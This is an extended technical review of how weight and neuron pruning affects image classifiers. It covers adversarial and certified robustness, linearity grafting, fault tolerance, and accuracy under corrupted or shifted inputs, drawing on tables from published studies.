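The result is weaker at 90% sparsity, where only three of the ten methods that remove single weights scored below 42.2%. Piras and colleagues' scores for two of these were lower than the published results, by about 5 points for MAD and 15 points for a method that prunes random networks. The third also removes the smallest weights, but before the main training. The result is stronger at 99%, where the simple method beat five of the ten, including TwinRep, though it was 8.5 points behind HARP.

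### Fine-tuning or the choice of weights?

Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, argue that fine-tuning matters more than the rule for choosing what to remove. They pruned channels from three kinds of image classifier by magnitude, by three more elaborate criteria, and at random. After the same fine-tuning, the pruned networks had similar clean and robust accuracy however the channels were chosen.

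In Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 experiments on CIFAR-10, the pruning procedure affected robustness much more than the criterion for choosing what to remove. Pruning cut the network's computation by about 75%. Robust accuracy under PGD was 8.1% with the Taylor criterion, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, and 8.4% with magnitude pruning. Adding adversarial examples to the fine-tuning data and adjusting each layer's share of the pruning to its sensitivity under attack raised these figures to 18.6% and 19.4%.

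However, these networks had only ordinary training before pruning, so they started with little robustness (10.1% under PGD), and most of their final robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning. The experiment is weaker evidence about networks that are already robust, where a bad mask can destroy that robustness. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA beat magnitude pruning by 7.6 points even though both used adversarial fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't always make up for a poor choice of weights to prune.

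The *S2AP* experiments make it possible to separate the two effects, because Piras and colleagues measured robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning. These are their AutoAttack results for HARP on CIFAR-10:

| Network and sparsity | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 90% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 41.0% | 42.2% |
| VGG-16, 90% | 41.7% | 45.5% |
| VGG-16, 99% | 24.2% | 41.4% |

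For ResNet-18, the mask alone preserved nearly all of the finished network's robustness. For VGG-16 at 99% pruning, fine-tuning recovered 17 points. Fine-tuning therefore matters more when the mask causes a larger loss of robustness.

Choosing a mask on the adversarial loss is also a kind of adversarial training. Piras and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 with random weights that were never trained, and selecting 10% of them gave 34.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same approach reached only 14.3% in the earlier benchmark, so it is not reliable, but the higher figure shows that a mask can add robustness when the search for it uses attacked images. An improvement after such a search therefore doesn't mean that having fewer weights made the network more robust.

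### Images near the decision boundary

Two networks with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) examined which clean CIFAR-10 images networks classified correctly before pruning but incorrectly after 90 or 95% of the weights were removed. They pruned with ADMM, HYDRA or ATMC, which combines pruning with other forms of compression. For each image, they used an attack to estimate the smallest change that would alter the unpruned network's prediction. The size of that change is the image's distance from the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another.

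The twelve pruned networks each lost between 3.2 and 6.0% of the test images, meaning they misclassified images that the unpruned network had classified correctly. Most of the lost images were close to the unpruned network's decision boundary. A randomly chosen lost image was closer to the boundary than a randomly chosen retained one 89 to 96% of the time. Pruning shifts the boundary slightly, which leaves the nearest images on the wrong side.

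Some images were misclassified before pruning but classified correctly afterward. The ADMM version of ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity corrected 5.0% of the images and lost 3.7%, so overall accuracy rose by only about 1.3 points even though about 8.7% of the images changed between right and wrong. The corrected images also tended to lie near the boundary, though the pattern was weaker than for the lost images. Fine-tuning alone might cause some of these changes.

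The finding suggests that robust accuracy is most at risk on images that only narrowly withstand attack. Suppose the smallest successful attack on an image needs a budget of 8.2. The image counts as robust at a budget of 8, but if pruning shifts the decision boundary slightly, the required budget could fall to 7.9. Piras and colleagues measured losses on clean images only, so this remains a prediction.

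### S2AP

The two-weight classifier kept switching masks because small changes in the importance scores changed which weight survived. Large networks have many weights close to the cut-off, and S2AP (score-space sharpness-aware adversarial pruning) aims to make their selection steadier. It adds a step to HYDRA, HARP or any other method that trains importance scores. Before each update, S2AP shifts the scores slightly in the direction that raises the adversarial loss. It computes the update from the shifted scores, then applies it to the original ones. This favours scores for which the loss stays low even if a few weights cross the cut-off. S2AP then fine-tunes the network in a similar way, with small harmful shifts to the surviving weights.

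On CIFAR-10 with 90% of ResNet-18's weights removed, S2AP raised HARP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.5% to 50.3% and HYDRA's from 46.8% to 47.3%. HARP's gain is larger than the variation between its runs (about 0.3 points), but HYDRA's results varied by more than a point, which is more than its gain. Before fine-tuning, HARP's gain was only 0.2 points, so most of the improvement at this sparsity seems to come from the new fine-tuning rather than a better mask. For VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP's mask was much better, with 36.4% accuracy before fine-tuning compared with 24.2% without S2AP.

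The 50.3% is also 0.9 points above the unpruned network's 49.4%, but the unpruned network did not get the 100 extra epochs of fine-tuning or the shifts to its weights.

Results on SVHN were more erratic. For a wide residual network, S2AP raised HYDRA's robust accuracy from 31.2% to 42.4% at 99% sparsity but lowered it from 44.0% to 38.9% at 95%. S2AP also made the mask search about 15% slower. Piras and colleagues extended adversarial pruning beyond convolutional networks by applying HYDRA to a small vision transformer. With 20% of its weights removed, the transformer had 26.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with HYDRA alone and 27.9% with S2AP added.

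### Hardware faults

A pruned network on a small device may lose more weights to hardware faults. In a stuck-at-zero fault, a chip defect fixes a weight at zero, which has the same effect as pruning that weight at random without fine-tuning. A pruned network might suffer more from such faults, since it has fewer weights to spare.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this in software on a small, adversarially trained MNIST network. They removed up to 80% of its smallest weights, retrained it, and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero. The table gives mean accuracy ± standard deviation over five runs, under PGD with a budget of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale.

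| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Without faults, pruning 80% of the weights reduced performance by less than two points. Random faults in 40% of the unpruned network's weights reduced it by about 30 points on average, which shows how much pruning relies on choosing the weights carefully and retraining afterwards.

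Pruning did not make the network clearly more sensitive to faults. After 80% pruning and 40% faults, only 12% of the original weights still worked, compared with 60% in the unpruned network at the same fault rate, yet the average accuracies were within six points of each other. The runs varied too much to rank the pruning levels. Adversarial training had a clearer effect. Beyond a fault rate of about 20%, adversarially trained networks lost noticeably more clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones.

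## Does removing unstable neurons make robustness provable?

Replacing unstable neurons with straight lines, or deleting them, makes it possible to prove robustness for many more images. It also usually makes the network somewhat easier to attack, so most of the published gains come from easier proofs rather than greater robustness. Pruning may add some real robustness when training already optimizes provable bounds.

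### How a proof works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a network's robustness for a given image. It first calculates the lowest and highest values that each neuron's input can take. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the highest value by multiplying each positive weight by the largest value it can receive and each negative weight by the smallest. It finds the lowest value by doing the opposite.

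For the class A image (0.6, 0.2) and a budget of 0.1, the first neuron of the six-weight network has an input between 0.985 and 1.395, so it is always on. The second has an input between −0.6 and −0.2, so it is always off. The score for every allowed image is then 2x₁ − 0.05x₂, which is at least 0.985, so the answer cannot change. With a budget of 0.25, the second neuron's input could reach 0.1. The neuron might then be on or off, which makes it unstable in the verification sense.

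Unstable neurons make proofs difficult because ReLU bends at zero. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3. The verifier can enclose the bent function between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two end points, (−1, 0) and (3, 3):

ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.75

The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1. The upper line is exact at both ends of the input range. Its largest gap is at z = 0, where it allows an output of 0.75 but the real output is 0. A stable neuron has no gap because its output is either 0 across the whole input range or z across the whole range.

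A gap can make a proof fail even though the network is robust. Suppose the score is 0.5 − h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(2z). The real score is 0.5 + ReLU(z), which is never below 0.5. But with straight-line bounds, the verifier must allow for h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0 when z = 0, which gives a score of −0.25. It can complete the proof by splitting the problem into two cases, because the score is 0.5 when z is negative and 0.5 + z otherwise.

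A network with U unstable neurons has up to 2^U cases to check. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which first bounds each unstable neuron's output with straight lines and splits a neuron into its two cases only when those bounds are too loose to decide the answer. Verifiers still often run out of time, and an image may be robust even if they find no proof. A network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between its verified accuracy and its accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

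A neuron whose input stays in the flat part of ReLU always outputs zero, so it is stable. Tocchetti and colleagues, however, describe unstable neurons as ones that "operate in the flat area of the function".

### Removing stable neurons without changing the network

Some neurons are stable for every possible input, not just near one image. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to remove such neurons while leaving the network's output exactly the same for every input in a chosen range. They find each neuron's lowest and highest input with mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that can represent the on/off choice of a ReLU. The network can then shrink in three ways:

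- A neuron that is always off can go, because it contributes nothing.
- A neuron that is always on can merge with others if its weights are a combination of theirs. For example, if h₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 1 and h₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 3, then h₂ = 2h₁ + 1. The next layer can use h₁ alone once its weights and constants take this into account.
- A layer in which every neuron is always on is a linear function, so it can become part of the next layer.

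The number of neurons that can be removed depends on how the network was trained. In MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, Serra and colleagues removed about 30 of the 200 neurons after training with a mild penalty on the absolute size of the weights. They removed none after training without the penalty, although accuracy was about 98% in both cases. The first method was slow, but *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) found all the stable neurons by solving a single optimisation problem. On CIFAR-10, this method was typically 183 times faster than the best earlier one and could remove up to 56% of the connections.

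Exact removal of stable neurons leaves clean and robust accuracy unchanged, but it also leaves every unstable neuron in place, so a verifier may have just as many cases to check. Verifiers can apply the same idea to one image at a time, and more neurons are stable for a single image. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) removes stable neurons from the optimisation problem for one image, not from the network, and cites evidence that more than half the neurons in common vision networks can be inactive.

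### Pruning to speed up proofs

In 2018, verifying even a small MNIST network could take impractically long. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) made this easier in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* by changing the network being verified. They started with adversarial training and added three measures one at a time. Perturbations could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

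| Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Average solving time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.2% | 19.0% | 2,970 seconds |
| Plus a penalty on absolute weight size | 99.0% | 82.2% | 22 seconds |
| Plus removal of weights below 0.001 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 12 seconds |
| Plus ReLU pruning | 98.9% | 91.6% | 6 seconds |

The verifier's time limit was an hour per image for the first network and only two minutes for the others, so the real difference is larger than the table shows. Most of that difference comes from the penalty applied during training. Removing tiny weights helps because it leaves fewer variables in the verifier's equations.

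ReLU pruning is an early form of replacing ReLUs with linear functions. Xiao and colleagues replaced a neuron's ReLU with zero if the neuron was on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function if it was off for fewer than 10%. Neither change noticeably lowered clean accuracy or accuracy under PGD. Pruning also made robustness easier to prove in this experiment.

They also added a training penalty for unstable neurons, called RS Loss. For a neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, the penalty is −tanh(1 + l·u), which is 0.96 for bounds of −1 and 3 and almost −1 for bounds of 1 and 3. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, adding RS Loss raised verified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3%. But accuracy under PGD fell from 31.3% to 26.8%, and clean accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%.

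The true robust accuracy was between 7.1% and 31.3% without RS Loss and between 20.3% and 26.8% with it, so either network could be more robust. The penalty mainly narrowed the range of uncertainty.

### Linearity grafting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, applied the idea to networks that had already been through adversarial training. They looked for neurons that are both unstable and unimportant, and replaced each one's ReLU with a straight line that further training can adjust:

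1. Count the images for which each neuron is unstable, rank the neurons by this count, and convert the rank to an instability score r_u between 0 and 1.
2. Rank the neurons by the size of the gradient at their outputs, and convert this rank to a significance score r_s between 0 and 1.
3. Choose the neurons with the highest values of γ·r_u − r_s. The number γ starts at 2 and falls to 0 as the selection proceeds, so instability matters most for the first choices and significance for the last.
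4. Replace ReLU(z) in the chosen neurons with az + b, where each neuron has its own a and b.
5. Fine-tune a, b and the network's other weights with adversarial training for 100 epochs.

Ordinary neuron pruning is the special case in which a and b are both fixed at zero. Chen and colleagues obtained slopes mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. If a line with slope 0.25 replaces the neuron with bounds −1 and 3, the output for z = 3 falls from 3 to 0.75. This removes the gap for the verifier, but the network loses the neuron's original behaviour and therefore needs fine-tuning.

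The main CIFAR-10 example is CNN-B, a small four-layer network. The table shows the results of changing half its neurons, with a perturbation budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. PGD used 100 steps and 100 random restarts, and the verifier was limited to five minutes per image.

| Change | Unstable neurons | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 37.4% |
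| Lines in randomly chosen neurons | 9.1% | 75.0% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| Zero in selected neurons | 5.6% | 73.2% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
| Lines in selected neurons | 5.4% | 74.1% | 58.8% | 50.4% |

Deleting the selected neurons accounts for 11 of the 13 points of improvement in verified accuracy. Replacing them with linear functions instead adds only two more points, or 20 of the 1,000 images tested. The choice of neurons matters more, since choosing them at random gained only about five points. Pruning methods that ignored instability, including versions of HYDRA and stochastic activation pruning, reached between 42.5% and 47.3%.

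The gain was larger on MNIST. With a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, grafting half the neurons of a seven-layer network called ConvBig raised verified accuracy from 0.1% to 82.3%. The original network withstood PGD on 97.1% of images, so almost all of its apparent robustness was unproven. The grafted network withstood PGD on 92.7%.

### Easier to prove, easier to attack

After grafting, robustness was much easier to prove on both datasets, but the networks were less resistant to actual attacks. The share of images that the MNIST network misclassified under PGD rose from 2.9% to 7.3%. Resistance fell even though the grafted networks had 100 more epochs of adversarial training than the originals. The original networks' true robust accuracy is unknown without a proof for every image, but there is no sign that grafting raised robust accuracy.

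Someone who needs a guarantee may still prefer the grafted network, because CNN-B can be proved robust on about half the images after grafting, compared with just over a third before. The original network is the better choice if the only goal is to make attacks as difficult as possible.

The tradeoff depends on how many neurons change and how the method selects them. Grafting 30% of CNN-B's neurons instead of 50% gave 49.0% verified accuracy and 60.9% accuracy under PGD, which is arguably a better compromise. Grafting 80% lowered accuracy under PGD to 48.3% and verified accuracy to 44.4%. An image that PGD can change to the wrong class cannot be proved robust, so too much grafting also reduces verified accuracy.

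Chen and colleagues also compared selection rules for the ConvBig network on CIFAR-10, again replacing half the neurons:

| Neurons replaced | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 68.1% | 1.3% |
| Least significant (−r_s) | 82.4% | 64.3% | 2.1% |
| Both scores, equal weight (r_u − r_s) | 77.9% | 59.9% | 14.5% |
| Both scores, instability doubled (2r_u − r_s) | 62.2% | 47.7% | 38.9% |
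| Most unstable (r_u) | 59.4% | 45.8% | 38.7% |
| Both scores, γ falling from 2 to 0 | 62.2% | 47.7% | 39.1% |

Pruning neurons for low significance alone barely helps verification, because many of them are already stable. Selecting them by instability accounts for nearly all the gain in proofs but also nearly all the loss of clean accuracy, so this network clearly relies on its unstable neurons. Combining the two criteria preserves almost three points more clean accuracy than using instability alone. The elaborate schedule for γ works almost no better than fixing it at 2.

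The method has also had weaker results with larger networks and budgets. On ConvHuge, which has 17 million parameters, the verifier ran out of memory on the ungrafted network. With half the neurons replaced, it proved robustness for 28.3% of CIFAR-10 images, but clean accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 62.6%. For CNN-B with a budget of 8, grafting half the neurons raised verified accuracy only from 0.3% to 4.7%.

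### Choosing neurons by the size of their gaps

Counting how often a neuron is unstable treats small and large gaps alike. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead score a neuron by the width of its input bounds multiplied by the weight that carries its output onward:

score = |w| · (u − l)

Suppose the neuron with bounds −1 and 3 has an outgoing weight of 0.5, and another with bounds −0.1 and 0.1 has an outgoing weight of 2. Both are unstable, but their scores are 2.0 and 0.4, so the first is likely to loosen the next layer's bounds more. The full score is the largest value over a set of training images and over the neurons already selected in the next layer, so Han and Kim work backwards from the last hidden layer. In each layer, they choose the 15% of neurons with the highest scores from the most unstable 80%, and fill the remaining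 places by instability alone.

They compared the two selection methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2. Each cell gives verified accuracy, with accuracy under PGD in parentheses.

| Network | Adversarial training only | Chen and colleagues' selection | Han and Kim's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B | 36.7% (63.0%) | 48.1% (57.4%) | 51.6% (57.2%) |
| ConvBig | 1.5% (74.0%) | 35.3% (61.5%) | 46.2% (58.3%) |
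| ConvHuge | 0.2% (74.1%) | 9.4% (62.2%) | 32.3% (62.6%) |

The new selection gives more proofs in all three networks, and in ConvHuge it doesn't lower accuracy under PGD any further. But both kinds of grafting leave the networks easier to attack than adversarial training alone does.

Han and Kim also add a slope loss, a penalty meant to push neurons towards being always on or always off. It depends on s, the slope of the verifier's upper line, which is 0.75 for bounds of −1 and 3. The printed formula, 1 − tanh(2(1 − s)²), is almost zero at s = 0 and highest at s = 1. It would push neurons only towards being off, so it may contain a mistake. With the slope loss and a budget of 8, verified accuracy for CNN-B was 21.4%, compared with 15.7% without the slope loss and 4.7% in the earlier grafting experiment.

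On MNIST, the newer grafting method reached 81.8% verified accuracy and the older one 95.3% when both used extra training penalties and removed small weights. The choice of neurons also mattered less than the theory might suggest. In a test on CNN-B, verified accuracy was 51.7% after grafting the neurons with the lowest scores and 52.0% after grafting those with the highest.

### Does grafting make the network less sensitive?

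Han and Kim explain the extra proofs with a theorem about the local Lipschitz constant, meaning the constant for inputs near a given image. Their Lemma 2 states that replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 never raises this constant. A network with one input shows that the statement is false for the true constant:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The first term is x for positive inputs and the second gives x for negative ones, so f(x) = x everywhere and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Near x = 0 both ReLUs are unstable. Replacing the second with a line of slope 1 turns ReLU(−x) into −x, which gives

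f(x) = ReLU(x) + x

This network outputs 2x for positive x, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. The line satisfies the lemma's condition, but the replacement doubles the network's sensitivity.

The proof uses a different quantity from the one in the lemma. It divides the width of the computed output bounds by 2ε, the width of the allowed input range. It also relies on an earlier lemma in which the replacement line must lie between the verifier's upper and lower lines. In the example, that holds only if the verifier uses z as the lower line for the replaced neuron. The results depend on this choice:

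| Network | True Lipschitz constant | Computed width / 2ε, with z as the lower lines | Computed width / 2ε, with 0 as the lower lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second ReLU replaced | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

With z as the lower lines, the computed quantity stays the same, as the lemma allows. With 0 as the lower lines, it rises from 1 to 1.5. The bounds on the altered network's output are then exact, but 1.5 is still below the true Lipschitz constant of 2, because the computed quantity measures the total change across the range, while the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest part. So the lemma holds only for the computed quantity, and only under an extra condition. Like the argument from norm products, it shows that a bound improves but does not establish that grafting makes a network less sensitive.

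Measurements on trained networks are more favourable, though they also include the effects of fine-tuning and the slope loss. Han and Kim report a local Lipschitz constant of 66.0 for CNN-B after adversarial training and 16.6 after their full method. They note that finding the exact constant takes too much computation, so these figures are presumably estimates or bounds. Even if sensitivity fell by that much, the margins between classes may have shrunk too, since accuracy under PGD fell from 63.0% to 56.4%.

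### Pruning with certified training

Grafting avoids certified training, which trains a network directly on computed bounds and takes much longer than adversarial training. Chen and colleagues found that grafting CNN-B gave slightly more proofs than a 2020 form of certified training, in about an hour instead of 16. Newer certified training methods have reversed that result. In Han and Kim's comparison, the best of them reached 58.3% verified accuracy and 61.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 51.6% and 57.2% for their grafting without the slope loss. Grafting still trained almost five times faster, and its clean accuracy was about two points higher.

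Pruning can also be combined with certified training. In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that this might help because removing a weight can only narrow the bounds that interval arithmetic gives for the next layer, and because sparse networks tend to have fewer unstable neurons. They tested nine variants of pruning, including one that adds a version of RS Loss which penalises unstable neurons less in channels that matter more to the network. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again.

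The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for magnitude pruning with a budget of 2. They pruned only the convolutional layers and did not report accuracy under attack for certified training.

| Training and pruning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, unpruned | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial, 97% of weights removed | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% |
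| Certified, unpruned | 54.1% | – | 43.0% |
| Certified, 87% of weights removed | 61.0% | – | 50.1% |

After adversarial training, the pattern was the same as for grafting, with more proofs but lower clean accuracy and less resistance to attack. Under certified training, clean and verified accuracy both rose by about seven points. Adding the stability penalty raised them slightly further, to 62.2% clean and 51.2% verified.

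The second gain probably includes some real robustness. Certified training usually leaves only a small gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack. In Han and Kim's tests, one such network had 49.5% verified accuracy and 51.8% under PGD. If the gap was similar for Li and colleagues' unpruned network, its true robust accuracy was at most about 45%, below the 50.1% they proved for the pruned one.

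That estimate is rough because they verified only 200 images, so each image counts for half a percentage point. They also verified the networks from every round of pruning and reported the one with the best verified accuracy, which favours the pruned networks. On the other hand, they averaged the certified-training results over five random starts and found gains on all three datasets they tried, and with a second form of certified training. But at a budget of 8, magnitude pruning raised verified accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%.

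The gain also depended on retraining from the start. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned network instead, verified accuracy was always lower and tended to collapse by the third round. Their results give more support to searching for a sparse network that is easier to train for provable robustness, much like a lottery ticket, than to repairing one that is already trained.

### Proving more about an unchanged network

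Better verifiers can produce more proofs without reducing accuracy. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses the assumptions behind each case to shrink the range of inputs that the verifier has to consider. In the six-weight network with a budget of 0.25, x₁ runs from 0.35 to 0.85 and x₂ from −0.05 to 0.45. In the case where the second neuron is on, x₂ must be at least as large as x₁, so both pixels must lie between 0.35 and 0.45. Every neuron's bounds then become much narrower.

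This cut the number of cases by up to 96% on some benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues built the method into α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 international verification competition. Earlier versions of the grafting experiments also used this verifier. Improvements like this could make some grafting unnecessary, but unstable neurons remain a serious obstacle. In Han and Kim's 2025 tests, α,β-CROWN still proved robustness for only 1.5% of CIFAR-10 images on the unmodified ConvBig network.

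Another option is to verify a pruned copy and keep using the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a condition for transferring the proof. If each class score differs by at most τ between the two networks for every allowed change to an image, the correct class could score τ lower in the original and a rival τ higher. The proof therefore transfers when the pruned copy's proven margin is greater than 2τ. For example, if τ is 0.3 and the proven margin is 0.8, the original's margin is at least 0.2 and its answer stays correct. The verifier must also prove that τ holds for every allowed change, and heavy pruning can make τ too large for the proof to transfer.

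## What does pruning do when inputs shift without an attacker?

Pruning can make a model worse at handling natural changes in its input while its accuracy on ordinary test images barely changes. The harm is clearest when pruning removes at least 90% of the weights, and it is often concentrated in particular kinds of images. Networks that go through many rounds of pruning and full retraining can match or slightly beat the original network on corrupted images, but they also get far more training.

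### Corrupted images and new domains

Some tests, such as ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, use copies of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images altered with noise, blur, fog, lower contrast and similar effects, at several levels of severity. These effects are not chosen to fool a particular model, so accuracy on the altered images measures performance under typical conditions rather than in the worst case.

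The other kind of test changes the style or source of the images. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Researchers train a model on three of these domains, test it on the fourth, and repeat until they have tested on each domain. OfficeHome works the same way, with 65 classes of everyday objects.

### How an average can hide a collapse

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 200 of them (2%) belong to a rare group, such as animals photographed at night.

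| Group | Images | Correct before pruning | Correct after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,800 | 9,220 (94.1%) | 9,360 (95.5%) |
| Rare | 200 | 180 (90.0%) | 40 (20.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,400 (94.0%) |

Accuracy on the rare group falls from 90% to 20%, but a gain of 1.4 points on the common group keeps the average at 94%. Even without that gain, the average would fall only to 92.6%.

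### Which classes and images change?

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for such hidden losses in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Even without pruning, two training runs of the same network disagree on some images, so the researchers trained 30 networks at each sparsity level and compared groups of networks rather than individual ones. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training instead of pruning finished networks.

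For each ImageNet class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then tested statistically whether this difference changed between the unpruned and pruned populations. They also counted the images for which the most common prediction differed between the two populations. The last row of the table is for unpruned networks with weights rounded from 32 to 16 bits.

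| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected (of 1,000) | Images with a different prediction (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| None, 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |

The test's 5% threshold would flag about 50 of the 1,000 classes by chance, and rounding to 16 bits should hardly change a network. The figures for 30% sparsity are therefore close to what chance would produce. At 90% sparsity the effect is clear, with 637 classes affected. More of these classes gained relative to the average than lost, but the losses were larger.

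The images whose predictions changed were already hard to classify before pruning. Of those that changed at 90% sparsity, unpruned networks classified only 39.8% correctly. This fits the finding by Piras and colleagues that pruning mostly changes predictions for images near the decision boundary.

Some of the changed predictions may not matter much. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images. Among the images whose predictions changed, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. About 59% showed several objects (40% of the others), and 44% required a choice between very similar classes (9% of the others). If a picture shows both a canoe and a paddle, a pruned network that answers "paddle" instead of "canoe" is marked wrong, but the mistake isn't serious.

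### Uneven errors in a hair-colour classifier

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied groups of people instead of object classes. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights during training lowered average accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%.

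They report that false positives (people wrongly classified as blond) rose by 50% for men but only 6% for women. They link this to the small number of blond men in the data and conclude that pruning preserves average performance by letting performance on rare groups fall. The table converts their relative changes into error rates, first before pruning and then at 95% sparsity.

| Group | Non-blond people classified as blond | Blond people missed | All errors |
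|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.9% → 1.4% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
| Women | 4.1% → 4.4% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 7.2% → 8.9% |

These figures make it less clear which group pruning harms more. The 50% increase in men's false positives amounts to half a percentage point, and it affects non-blond men, who are common in the data. Among blond people, the miss rate rose more for women (7.7 points) than for men (5.3 points). The overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

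The difference by age is clearer, with errors rising from 2.5% to 3.7% for older men but only from 2.3% to 2.5% for young men. Pruning affected groups unevenly, but errors did not rise most for blond men, the rarest combination of sex and hair colour. The networks had missed most of them even before pruning.

### Noise does more damage than blur

Hooker and colleagues also tested their ImageNet networks on corrupted images, and found that pruning made them more sensitive to every kind of damage. These are some of the results:

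| Test images | Unpruned | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% |

Most of the additional fragility from pruning is specific to noise. At 90% sparsity, accuracy falls by 13 to 17 percentage points on the three kinds of noise in the detailed results. The largest loss, on impulse noise, is 40% in relative terms. Accuracy on the other nine corruptions falls by 4 to 6 points, not much more than the 4.1 points lost on unaltered images.

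They also used ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36% after pruning, or from about 67 correct images to 27. That is a 60% relative drop, but the test adds little evidence because the unpruned networks already failed on almost all of the images.

### How much pruning can a network tolerate?

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured "prune potential", the highest sparsity at which a pruned network still performs as well as the original on a given test, rather than accuracy at a fixed sparsity. Earlier work had removed 89% of the weights or 84% of the filters from a ResNet56 while keeping its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Liebenwein and colleagues asked whether the same network could be pruned as much and still match the original on noisy or corrupted images.

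Unlike Hooker and colleagues, they started with fully trained networks. They removed the lowest-scoring weights or filters, retrained with the full original schedule, and repeated. They tested four scoring methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and an object segmentation dataset, running each experiment three times. Two of the methods use only the size of the weights, and the other two also use activations.

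The prune potential varied greatly between tests and was significantly lower on the more challenging ones. Training on altered images recovered some of the lost robustness, but pruned networks still suffered disproportionately from shifts in the data. Liebenwein and colleagues therefore advise against any pruning if unexpected shifts may occur in use. They recommend moderate pruning when engineers know some of the likely shifts, and full pruning only when training can cover all of them.

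To compare networks, Liebenwein and colleagues took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, found the tenth of the pixels that mattered most to one network, and showed only those pixels to another. By this measure, pruned networks resembled their unpruned parent more than a separately trained network did. So a pruned network can stay close to the original on familiar images and still be more fragile on unfamiliar ones.

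Prune potential can make a small loss of accuracy look large. Suppose a network's accuracy on clear images is 95% at every sparsity up to 90%. In fog, its accuracy is 80% with either none or half of its weights removed, and 79.5% with 90% removed. With no loss allowed, the prune potential is at least 90% on clear images but could be as low as 50% in fog, even though removing 90% of the weights lowers accuracy there by only half a point. Engineers therefore also need to know how much accuracy falls once pruning exceeds the prune potential.

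### Pruned networks that beat the original

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that earlier studies had found harm because they used unsuitable pruning methods. They compared six:

- **Fine-tuning** prunes a finished network once and then trains it for another 40 epochs.
- **Gradual pruning** removes weights during training, as in the experiments by Hooker and colleagues.
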